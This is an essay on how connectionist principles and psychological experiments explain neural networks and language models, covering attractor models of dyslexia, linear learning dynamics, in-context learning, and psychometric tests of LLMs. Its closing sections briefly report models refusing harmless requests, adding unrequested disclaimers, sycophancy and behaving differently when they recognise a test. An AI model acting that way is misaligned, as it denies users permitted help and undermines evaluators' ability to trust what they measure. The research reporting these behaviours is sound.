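In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, Seidenberg (1993) describes two ways psychologists can use networks. They can implement an existing theory in a network, which then serves as a kind of statistical tool, or they can treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. He argues that only the second use leads to explanatory theories. A descriptive theory organises the data on a task and predicts more data of the same sort, whereas an explanatory theory derives the data from a few concepts that have support from outside the task. Goldsmith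 (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, quotes Seidenberg's formula for connectionist theories: "general connectionist principles in conjunction with domain-specific boundary conditions". In reading aloud, the boundary conditions include the spellings and sounds of English and how often each word occurs.

The errors of Plaut and McClelland's network show how a descriptive theory differs from an explanatory one. A descriptive theory would record that the network made errors only on rare exceptions. An explanatory theory starts from backpropagation. Whenever GAVE, SAVE or CAVE comes up in training, the we weight changes favour the usual vowel for -AVE and work against the correct vowel for HAVE. HAVE appears often enough in training to outweigh these changes, but a rare exception does not. The network can still learn a rare regular word because training on similarly spelled words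 sets the weights it needs. Frequency should therefore matter more for exceptions than for regular words, and Goldsmith reports that Seidenberg counted a link between frequency and consistency among the new claims of his reading model. This helps explain the network's errors whether or not people learn to read in the same way.

Seidenberg made some of his claims about reading before the modelling and drew others from its results. The later claims call for more caution, because a modeller who has seen a result can nearly always find a principle that fits it. They are justified when they predict the behaviour of another network.

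Goldsmith adds that Green was wrong to look for the theory in the model, because it is scientists who put forward theories. A modeller tries out architectures, codes and learning rules, often treating the network as an experimental subject, and then states what they have learned in an article. This answers McCloskey's complaint that a finished network is not a theory, since nobody has to claim that it is, but it doesn't show that the article's claims about the network are true. Goldsmith also reports McClelland's 1988 view that connectionism offers conceptual tools, which psychologists should judge by their usefulness and not as right or wrong. That standard is reasonable for tools but too lenient for explanations, because a principle explains what a network did only if the network could have turned out to violate it.

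### Attractors and the errors of damaged networks

Goldsmith's main example is a study of deep dyslexia by Plaut and Shallice (1993). Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading CANARY as "parrot", and also visual errors, such as reading CAT as "cot". The mixture is puzzling if spelling and meaning belong to separate stages, because one injury seems to have damaged both. Hinton and Shallice (1991) had reproduced this mixture by damaging a network, but they had made many arbitrary choices. Plaut and Shallice therefore varied how they defined the task of reading via meaning, the number and layout of units, the training procedure, and the way they evaluated the network before and after damage. The pattern of errors was surprisingly insensitive to these changes. In all the networks, familiar word meanings formed stable attractors.

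An attractor is a state that a network settles into from many nearby states. A single unit can have attractors if it feeds its activation back to itself. Suppose the weight on this connection is 10 and the bias is −5. From an activation of 0.6, the net input is 1, so the next activation is 0.73, then 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99, where it stays. From 0.4, the activation goes to 0.27, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01. The unit thus has two attractors, and a small change in its starting activation does not affect which one it settles into unless the change crosses 0.5.

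The state of a network is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and each attractor has a basin, the region of starting points that lead to it. In the dyslexia networks, a word's spelling put the network somewhere in the basin of the right meaning, and feedback among the units then moved it to the attractor. Damage shifts the starting points and the borders of the basins, so the network may settle on a neighbouring meaning, which is a semantic error. Similar spellings also tend to start the network from nearby points, even if the words have unrelated meanings, so the same damage can turn CAT into "cot".

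This is a good explanation of why one lesion produces both kinds of error, and it does not mention any particular unit or weight. It also answers Green's complaint about optional features more fully than the two reading networks did, because Plaut and Shallice deliberately varied many of those features. The evidence that attractors are responsible is less complete. Goldsmith lists three other properties that Plaut and Shallice thought important: distributed codes for spelling and meaning, learning by gradual error reduction, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. If every version of the network has all four properties, varying other features can't separate the contributions of these four. Isolating the contribution of attractors would require networks that lack them but are otherwise alike.

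### Exact laws and approximate rules

Psychological models often contain rules, such as the spelling-to-sound rules of the dual-route model, and it is not obvious how rules relate to a network that only adds up numbers. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that exact numerical equations govern the network at the level of units and weights. In his account, concepts correspond to patterns over many units, and rules can describe the interactions among these patterns only approximately because they are too complicated for any exact and complete set of rules. He compared this to physics, where classical mechanics describes large objects well although quantum mechanics is the accurate underlying theory.

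His example is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over many of these combinations, so no single unit stands for it. The units update hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer.

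Rules such as Ohm's law describe the network well under ideal conditions but poorly otherwise. If the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it always answers correctly, as if it contained Ohm's law as an explicit rule. Parts of the answer even become fixed in roughly the order in which a rule-based program would deduce them. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many laws as it can and violates the rest. If time is short, it may settle on a wrong answer.

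Smolensky explains categories similarly. He describes a network with 40 units for features of rooms, whose weights come from statistics on how people describe imagined rooms. When the units for "ceiling" and "oven" are switched on, the network settles into a state that includes a coffee cup and no fireplace. A prototypical bathroom or office is an attractor of the whole network, which has no unit for any type of room.

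Smolensky's examples help with Green's question about what psychological terms stand for in a network. A term for a rule or category may stand for a regularity in how the network settles, which a search through the components would miss. The examples also show that a psychological description can be useful without being exact, though whether trained networks have symbol-like structure is a separate question. They show only that such a description is possible, because Smolensky built the circuit network's expertise in by hand rather than training it.

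The proposal also has a gap, because the exact laws for a trained network are just its activation formula and its weights, which don't make it intelligible. The interesting work is deriving the higher-level description from these laws and showing where that description fails. Smolensky gave this task to connectionist theory, and thirty years later a group that included McClelland carried it out for a very simple kind of network.

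### Why stronger regularities come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied deep linear networks. These have an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without transforming it further. The input is an item and the output is a list of its properties. In their small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property. The animals can also move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals.

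Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into separate regularities. Each regularity pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength, $s$. One pairs the difference between the animals and the plants with the difference between moving and having roots. A weaker one pairs the difference between the canary and the salmon with the difference between flying and swimming.

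Let $c$ be the strength with which the weights into the hidden layer carry a regularity, and $d$ the strength with which the weights out of it do. The strength of the regularity in the whole network is their product, $a = cd$. When the learning rate is small, backpropagation changes the two layers according to

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training examples, and $\tau$ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The bracket is the error that remains. Each layer's change is also proportional to the strength of the other layer, so when both are near zero, learning barely moves even though the error is large. If training starts from small random weights, $c$ and $d$ are roughly equal, and the equations combine into

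$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

The solution, for a starting strength $a_0$, is the learning curve

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

It is S-shaped. The strength stays close to zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Setting $a(t)$ to $s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the regularity:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

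In Saxe and colleagues' example data, the animal–plant distinction has a strength of 4.85 and the canary–salmon distinction has a strength of 2.80. They set $a_0$ to 0.0001. The half-learning time is then $10.79\tau/9.70 = 1.11\tau$ for the stronger regularity and $10.24\tau/5.60 = 1.83\tau$ for the weaker one. If $\tau$ were 1,000 passes through the data, these times would be 1,112 and 1,829 passes. The table adds the times at which each regularity reaches 10% and 90% of its final strength, and the half-learning time in a shallow network, whose inputs connect directly to its outputs.

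| Regularity | Strength | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal–plant | 4.85 | 0.89τ | 1.11τ | 1.34τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary–salmon | 2.80 | 1.44τ | 1.83τ | 2.22τ | 0.69τ |

The deep network has nearly finished learning to separate animals from plants before it has learned a tenth of the difference between canary and salmon. It therefore learns in stages, although the training data and procedure never change. The shallow network learns both distinctions at the same pace from the same data, so the order of learning depends on the hidden layer as well as the strengths.

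The same equations also imply that, between the two stages, the network's hidden patterns hardly distinguish the canary from the salmon, and its output for "can fly" is about half the canary's final value for both animals. The output for the salmon later falls to zero. Young children make comparable mistakes, such as saying that worms have bones, which nobody taught them. Saxe and colleagues prove that the shallow network never goes through such a phase.

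The other effect is on how the network generalises new facts. Suppose it learns that the oak has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It will then extend the property more strongly to items whose hidden patterns are more similar to the oak's. When the network has learned the animal–plant distinction but nothing finer, the rose gets the property at full strength and the canary at about 0.21. By the end of training, the rose gets it at about 0.37 and the canary at about 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow with age.

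Saxe and colleagues also analysed data they generated from a branching tree, in which features pass from ancestor to descendant with a small chance of changing at each branch. Broader distinctions are always stronger in such data, so a deep linear network must learn broad categories before narrow ones. This is close to what Seidenberg wanted from an explanatory theory, because one equation, given the structure of the data, yields the order of learning, the stages, the temporary errors and the narrowing of generalisation.

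### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Most trained networks are nonlinear, and the evidence that the principle extends to them is mainly that a nonlinear network and a linear one developed in similar ways. Rogers and McClelland (2004) trained a nonlinear network on the properties of animals and plants. Its hidden patterns separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues derived the development of their linear network entirely from the equations, and their plot of it looked much the same. The order of learning and its stage-like character thus seem to carry over to nonlinear networks. This is encouraging, but the comparison is visual and the training set was very small.

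The formulas for linear networks don't carry over to large language models. They assume a small learning rate, roughly uncorrelated inputs, and small random starting weights. Saxe and colleagues warn that a network which already has substantial knowledge can learn quite differently, and this applies to any large language model that is trained further after it has learned to predict text. A linear network also can't compute everything a nonlinear one can. However many layers it has, it is equivalent to a shallow linear network, so it can't solve even the "exclusive or" task. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers very little of semantic cognition and leaves out, among other things, processing that depends on context.

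A prediction about a language model would therefore have to be looser, for example that it learns common and consistent patterns in text before rare and irregular ones. Calculating its half-learning times would require a measure of how strong each regularity in its training text is and an equation for how its layers interact, and the linear theory provides neither.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

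Large language models raise a further problem for principles about weight changes, because much of what they learn involves no weight changes. A prompt might pair "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow", and end with "plum". A model can often continue the pattern while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to ordinary in-weight learning, in which backpropagation adjusts the weights.

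Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, used the distinction to explain why the best order of practice depends on the task. People learn tasks governed by a simple rule better when related examples are grouped together (blocked practice), but learn tasks without one better when examples come in random order (interleaved practice). Many psychologists explain this with two learning systems, one that tests rules and one that adjusts gradually. Ordinary networks do badly with blocked practice because training on a second block overwrites what they learned from the first. This catastrophic forgetting occurs because the same weights help code many different items.

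The first task had 64 items that differed on two dimensions, much like lines that vary in length and orientation. In the rule-like version, one dimension decided whether an item belonged to category A or B. In the rotated version, both dimensions mattered. Russin and colleagues trained a transformer on 32 items, either blocked by category or interleaved, and tested it on the rest. With in-weight learning alone, the transformer did better in both versions when the items were interleaved.

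They then trained a network on many different categorisation tasks, so that it learned to learn new tasks from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, the network did well on new rule-like tasks, better when the examples were blocked than when they were interleaved, but it struggled on rotated tasks. Finally they let the weights change as well, and the same network showed both human effects. On rule-like tasks with blocked examples, in-context learning succeeded immediately, which left little error to change the weights. On rotated tasks in-context learning failed, so the errors changed the weights, and interleaving worked better.

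A second task used coloured animals, each with a place on a five-by-five grid. In the rule-like version, colour fixed one coordinate and the type of animal fixed the other. The network saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. With in-context learning, but not without it, the network could place the blue alligator by combining what it had learned about blue things and about alligators. It did this better after blocked examples, as people do on this task. On a rotated grid, the network did better with interleaving. The original human study did not test that case, so researchers can check the prediction on people.

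Connectionist principles clearly explain the interaction between the two kinds of learning. Weight changes depend on error, so whatever removes the error also stops the weights from changing, and this would hold for any network that learns by backpropagation. It is less clear that these principles explain the blocking advantage. Russin and colleagues had trained the network on rule-like tasks with blocked examples, and they confirmed that this choice of training data determined whether the advantage appeared. Their stated principle is only that in-context learning *can* have such a preference. That is enough to refute a claim that a single network could never show both effects, but not to predict when one will.

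Russin and colleagues also gave the grid task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with the examples in the prompt and no change to the weights. Both generalised well on the rule-like version, did better with blocked examples and did poorly on the rotated version. This is stronger evidence that ordinary text can produce the blocking advantage, because nobody had trained these models specifically for the task. Russin and colleagues suggest that readers of human writing benefit from taking in consecutive sentences in order, but they call this speculation and say the mechanism inside the models is unknown. They didn't test in-weight learning in the language models because of the cost.

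A network's mechanism can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. In another experiment, on learning to predict the next state in a sequence, people again did much better with blocked practice, while a standard recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, did the reverse. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) accounts for the human result with a network called LCNet, which keeps separate representations for different contexts. The blocking advantage can thus come from separate representations in one network and from a learned way of using the prompt in another. Russin and colleagues suspect that in people it depends partly on brain architecture, some of which has no counterpart in their transformers.

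### Whether principles explain a particular network

Rakover's point that the rules of chess don't explain one player's success suggests an objection to this approach. Connectionist principles apply to every network of a certain kind. They may explain why such networks learn as they do, but they seem unable to explain what a particular network has learned.

As it stands, the objection overlooks the boundary conditions. Saxe and colleagues can say which categories a particular linear network will learn if they know its training data. Take a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features in all. A feature occurs with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. They define the category's coherence as

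$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and show that the network doesn't learn the category at all if $C$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it to some degree. A category of 35 items and 35 features has a coherence of 0.97, and the network misses it. That is a definite claim about the content of one network.

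The principles can also explain what two networks have in common. Saxe and colleagues trained two linear networks on the same task from different small random weights. Individual hidden units responded differently in the two networks, but the similarities between the hidden patterns for different items were nearly identical. Two networks that both encode that dogs have fur may therefore share a pattern of similarities, although Ramsey, Stich and Garon claim that they need have nothing describable in common. Comparing single units and weights would miss this pattern. The result also partly answers Coltheart's worry that random starting weights make the outcome arbitrary.

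However, the result depends on small starting weights. Two networks that started with large weights learned the same mapping from inputs to outputs but ended up with different internal similarities between items. Knowing the task or observing the networks' behaviour would not be enough to tell how either one was organised inside.

A revised objection, which is harder to answer, is that principles and data may show which distinctions a network has learned without showing its functional architecture. Error-driven learning explains why Plaut and McClelland's network had trouble with rare exceptions, but it would explain this equally well if the hidden units had split into two routes. The boundary conditions are also a problem for a language model, because they include an enormous amount of text, which the company that trained the model may not have published.

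In-context learning makes the difficulty worse. In Russin and colleagues' experiments, learning through weight changes worked better with interleaved examples, but in-context learning worked better with blocked ones. A psychologist who applied the principle of catastrophic forgetting to in-context learning would have predicted the wrong result. Training had produced a second learning process whose properties nobody could have inferred from the principles of the first. Researchers found the blocking advantage in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by giving the models blocked and interleaved examples and comparing the answers.

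## Psychological experiments on networks

Russin and colleagues gave language models the same examples in two orders and compared the answers. Psychologists have long made similar comparisons with people. In 1868, Donders timed people on tasks that seemed to differ by a single mental step, and used the difference in times to estimate how long that step took, though nobody could observe it. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) proposed studying networks with the same kind of experiment. An experimenter only needs to control the network's inputs and record its outputs.

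Taylor and Taylor borrow psychology's methods but not its findings. They see no reason to expect a network to behave like a person unless somebody modelled it on the human brain or mind. They also distinguish experiments from benchmarks, the standard tests engineers use to compare networks. A network may score well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its designer's latest idea, so a high score doesn't explain why the network did well. In an experiment, as psychologists use the word, researchers test an explanation by trying to make it fail.

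### From a behaviour to its cause

Taylor and Taylor recommend four steps:

1. Find a behaviour that changes reliably with the task, the training, the architecture or the environment.
2. Propose a cause and vary it alone, so that rival explanations predict a different result.
3. Find the conditions under which the behaviour stops.
4. Change the network as the explanation suggests, and check that its behaviour changes as predicted.

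An experiment on PilotNet, which steers self-driving cars from camera images, illustrates the second step. Its creators suspected that it steered by certain contours on the ground. They shifted only those contours in one set of images, everything except the contours in another, and the whole image in a third. Shifting the contours changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting everything else hardly changed it. If PilotNet had relied on some other part of the scene, shifting everything else would have had a large effect.

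The fourth step is rarely possible with people. Leibo and colleagues found that UNREAL, an agent trained by reward, had poorer visual acuity than humans. They predicted that large objects would distract it from the task of pointing to the object on the left, and it did learn more slowly when the distractor was large. They then gave it an input filter modelled on the fovea, the part of the human eye with the sharpest vision, and its performance improved.

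Taylor and Taylor respond to the worry that such experiments only catalogue inputs and outputs. They studied MSDNet, an image classifier that can stop early when a picture is easy. Its response times fell into five plateaus, which they traced to five internal classifiers at which it could stop. So they learned something about its architecture from the outside. But this worked because MSDNet does less computing on easy pictures. Many image networks perform the same calculations on every picture, so their response times would not show these plateaus.

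*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to language models. The experiments concern constructs, which are theoretical quantities, such as capabilities, that nobody can measure directly. The experimenter predicts that a model will show behaviour Y if it has construct X, and behaviour Z if it doesn't. They must then rule out other causes of Y and ask whether a model that doesn't show Y really lacks X, since people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong. Linguists call this the difference between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion.

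Richard Shiffrin and Melanie Mitchell also called for psychological methods in a 2023 commentary on Binz and Schulz's experiments on GPT-3. These methods are practical because they work on commercial models whose weights are secret. Rakover doubted that they would produce successful explanations, but whether they do depends on what the experiments find.

### Shape, colour and texture

Young children who learn a word for a new object tend to extend it to other things of the same shape. In 2017 Ritter and colleagues tested an image network for the same bias. They showed it an unfamiliar object with two possible matches, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and kept features such as the background constant. The network matched the object by shape much more often than by colour.

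Geirhos and colleagues then reported an apparently opposite result. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When an answer named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, did so about 22% of the time.

The two results are compatible, because Ritter and colleagues set shape against colour whereas Geirhos and colleagues set it against texture. A network that relied most on texture, less on shape and least on colour could produce both, provided that texture did not favour either candidate in Ritter's test. The measures also differed, since one test recorded which objects the network treated as similar and the other recorded which label it chose. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues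 (2026) call the assumption connecting a model's output to a psychological measure a linking hypothesis, and warn that a strong match under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another. "Shape bias" is therefore an incomplete description of a network unless the test is also specified.

To investigate the cause, Geirhos and colleagues also retrained the network on pictures whose textures no longer indicated what the object was, and its share of shape answers rose to about 81%. The architecture was the same, so Taylor and Taylor conclude that the texture bias came mainly from regularities in the original training pictures. The result is good evidence for this, since a bias built into the architecture should have survived the retraining.

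Texture bias does not hold for all trained networks. In 2023 researchers at Google reported that a network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time on the same kind of test.

A finding about one network may not hold for another with the same design. Ritter and colleagues found that the strength of the shape bias varied greatly between copies that differed only in their random starting weights, although the copies classified pictures about equally well. This supports Coltheart's worry about random starts. In Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, Princeton researchers suggest training perhaps 30 copies of a model from different starting weights and comparing groups of copies. This is sensible for small networks but very expensive for large language models, so most experiments on large language models describe a single trained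 network.

### Predictions from the training task

Hagendorff and colleagues describe another strategy, starting from the problem a network was trained to solve. A language model learns to predict text, and most of its training text is probable. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

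One experiment tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, MAKE becomes ZNXR. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. A program that applied the rule to each letter would score equally on both, so GPT-4 was doing something else at least part of the time.

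In Marr's terms, the experiment starts at the computational level and yields only a negative conclusion about the algorithmic level, because several procedures would favour probable answers. The model might decode part of the message and guess the rest, or it might decode everything and then replace an odd result with a likelier one. Distinguishing between these would require further tests, such as an analysis of which letters the model got wrong.

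Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, an early model of this kind. It did much better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better when the answer or the task was probable, and it used less intermediate text in those cases.

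GPT-4 and o1 are old models. If a newer model decodes every message correctly, its accuracy can't show the effect, but the length of its intermediate text might, much as response times show which tasks people find harder even when they make no errors. Shah and colleagues caution that a longer text does not necessarily mean more of the process under study, and that the text may not cause the final answer at all.

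### Visual search and the binding problem

People can quickly find a green dot among red dots however many red dots there are, but they take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts as the number of letters grows. Treisman and Gelade proposed in 1980 that people register colours and shapes across the whole scene at once, but must attend to one place at a time to combine them. The problem of combining the features that belong to one object is known as the binding problem. If people have to answer too quickly to search place by place, their accuracy on the harder search falls steeply as items are added.

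Campbell and colleagues reasoned that a language model that takes in a whole image at once should perform like a person in a hurry. Ananthaswamy reports their results for GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Adding distractors didn't affect the models' accuracy on the easy search, but rapidly reduced it on the harder one. The easy search is a useful control because it shows that the models don't fail whenever a picture contains many objects.

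Here a psychological theory predicted a pattern of success and failure that would not be expected from a model's ability to describe complicated photographs. The explanation in terms of binding is less certain than the pattern. In Ananthaswamy's examples, the easy display contains dots and the hard one contains letters, so the models could also do worse on the hard one because they have trouble telling small Ls from Ts. Using large circles and squares in both displays would test this. Shah and colleagues would also want the models to match people on several related tasks. Researchers sought similar breadth with Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in many experiments.

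Not all networks that process images fail this way. UNREAL searched efficiently even when it had to combine features. Newer models have since replaced the four that Campbell and colleagues tested, so their result is evidence only about those four.

### Stories with one detail changed

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. In a standard test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Someone who understands false beliefs will say that the character expects chocolate. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-old children on such tests.

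A model could also answer correctly by following the cruder rule that people believe labels. Ullman tested for this by making the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn despite the chocolate label. The model still answered that she expected chocolate. Binz and Schulz had similarly found that GPT-3 often matched people on decision problems in their original wording but went badly wrong after small changes. These results suggest that the models relied on surface features of the stories, but only for the models and stories that the researchers tested.

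A model's failure on a test can also mislead. Millière describes an experiment from which Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models such as GPT-2 handle deeply nested sentences worse than people do. However, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added comparable examples to the prompt, language models did better than people, even in the hardest conditions.

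A larger 2024 study of theory of mind by Strachan and colleagues found that a single test could underrate one model and overrate another. The test used stories in which someone gives offence unknowingly, for instance by insulting curtains that a friend has just bought. GPT-4 did poorly when asked whether the speaker knew, and LLaMA2 seemed to outperform people. The raw scores did not reveal the reasons for these results. In follow-up versions of the test, GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to an answer, whereas LLaMA2 seemed to have a general tendency to answer that speakers did not know. GPT-4 otherwise matched or exceeded people on tests of false belief, indirect requests and misdirection, so GPT-3's failures can't be assumed to apply to later models.

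### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two classic requirements. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and should agree more closely than tests of different constructs do (discriminant validity). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds ecological validity, which requires test scores to match behaviour in realistic tasks.

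Psychologists often assume that the answer $x_i$ to item $i$ of a questionnaire depends on the strength $\eta$ of an underlying construct:

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, $\nu_i$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Suppose that for people the baseline of some item is 1 and its loading is 0.5. A person whose construct has strength 4 will answer 3 on average. If the baseline for language models is 3 and the loading is 0, every model will also answer 3 on average, so only the person's score carries information about the construct.

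Comparing people with models on a questionnaire requires measurement invariance. In its strong form, this means that each item has the same baseline and loading in both groups. *Position* (2025) argues that without a test of invariance, researchers cannot interpret a model's score as they would a person's. If invariance fails, either the questionnaire is flawed or personality, if models have it, works differently in them than in people.

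The evidence so far suggests that personality questionnaires do not measure the same traits in language models as in people. These questionnaires include pairs of opposite items, such as one about being talkative and another about being quiet, that are scored in opposite directions. People's answers to both items reflect the same trait, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers tend to group by scoring direction instead. A general tendency to agree could cause this. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also reports a poor fit between models' answers and the structure found in people, but notes that the method may be at fault. When Ye and colleagues inferred values from text that models wrote freely, they largely recovered the structure of human values that fixed questionnaires had missed.

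### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested ecological validity by giving 12 language models questionnaires and then measuring their behaviour. The models had been trained to follow instructions. One questionnaire covered self-regulation and the other covered the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To measure risk-taking, the researchers had each model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and honesty about confidence.

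The models' answers to the questionnaires were fairly stable, and training to follow instructions made them more stable. But only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, close to the 50% expected by chance. A large model from the Qwen family was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. Instructing the models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

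Defenders of psychological testing can reply that this test was unfair, because broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, and because each model answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this reply with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Following the Theory of Planned Behavior, they asked questions about one specific action, such as whether the respondent intends to turn cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

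When the questions and the task appeared in one conversation, the average correlation for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40. Under the same conditions, three of 88 correlations with Big Five traits were significant at the 5% level, and about four would be expected by chance. So part of the reply is right, because specific questions can predict what broad ones do not.

However, the questions seem to have influenced the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. The correlation could arise because the model's earlier answers were still in its prompt. When the questions and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for some other behaviours, such as implicit bias. Models that reported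 a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59 within a conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. But it is hard to predict behaviour from such a questionnaire without knowing about the reversal in advance.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, examined another possible explanation, that human trait words don't fit language models. He wrote 300 new items about things these models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers of 25 models produced five consistent factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected open-ended responses from the same models, and 151 people rated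 a sample of those responses.

| Study | Questionnaire | Same conversation as the task? | Agreement with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Big Five and self-regulation | No | 52% of significant associations in the human direction |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Big Five | Yes | Best correlations on three tasks 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Planned behaviour | Yes | Mean correlation on three tasks 0.40 |
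| Contreras | Items written for language models | No | Mean correlation 0.09 |

Unreliable measurements can hide a real correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation $r$ by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{corrected} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For guardedness, Contreras's observed correlation was −0.14. The reliability of the human ratings was 0.62 and that of the questionnaire was close to 1, so the corrected correlation is about −0.14/0.79, or −0.18. Unreliable ratings therefore don't explain why the questionnaire failed here. Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction, but with only 25 models that estimate is very uncertain.

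These studies do not all test the same prediction. Contreras compared models with one another, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model's results under different settings and instructions. A questionnaire might rank models correctly without predicting how any one model varies across settings and instructions, or the reverse. Still, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compared models with one another, testing 25 in scenarios derived closely from the questionnaire's statements, and the questionnaire answers often failed to predict how the models ranked.

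### How much better controls can repair

Hagendorff and colleagues accept many of these problems and recommend remedies. Experimenters should write new versions of published tasks, because the originals may be in a model's training data. They should try many wordings, shuffle the order of the answer options and repeat each item. They should treat questionnaire results as facts about a model under a certain prompt, not about its general character.

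This advice addresses the serious problem of test items appearing in training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* and found strong signs that they had memorised items from popular questionnaires. The models could also adjust their answers to reach a target score. Contamination might also explain why many human-like reasoning errors largely disappeared from newer models, though Hagendorff and colleagues note that these models may simply have become capable enough to solve the problems.

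The remedies work better for experiments in which a model performs a task than for questionnaires in which it describes itself. Researchers used a transparent bag to expose a false success and matched instructions to expose a false failure. Contreras used new questionnaire items and asked each one 30 times in fresh conversations, but the scores were still a poor guide to behaviour. Rewording a test also does not solve the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

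Contreras also found that using language models instead of people to judge behaviour, a common shortcut, can mislead researchers. On responsiveness, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A researcher who relied on the language-model judges alone would have thought the responsiveness scale reasonably valid. The evidence for this difference is a single test at the 4% level, so it needs replication.

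For some behaviours, a model may have no stable disposition to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tasks in separate conversations with the same settings. Implicit bias was almost identical each time and honesty was partly consistent, but a model's sycophancy in one conversation did not predict its sycophancy in the next, so even a well-designed questionnaire could not have predicted it.

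## Whether predicting behaviour is enough to explain it

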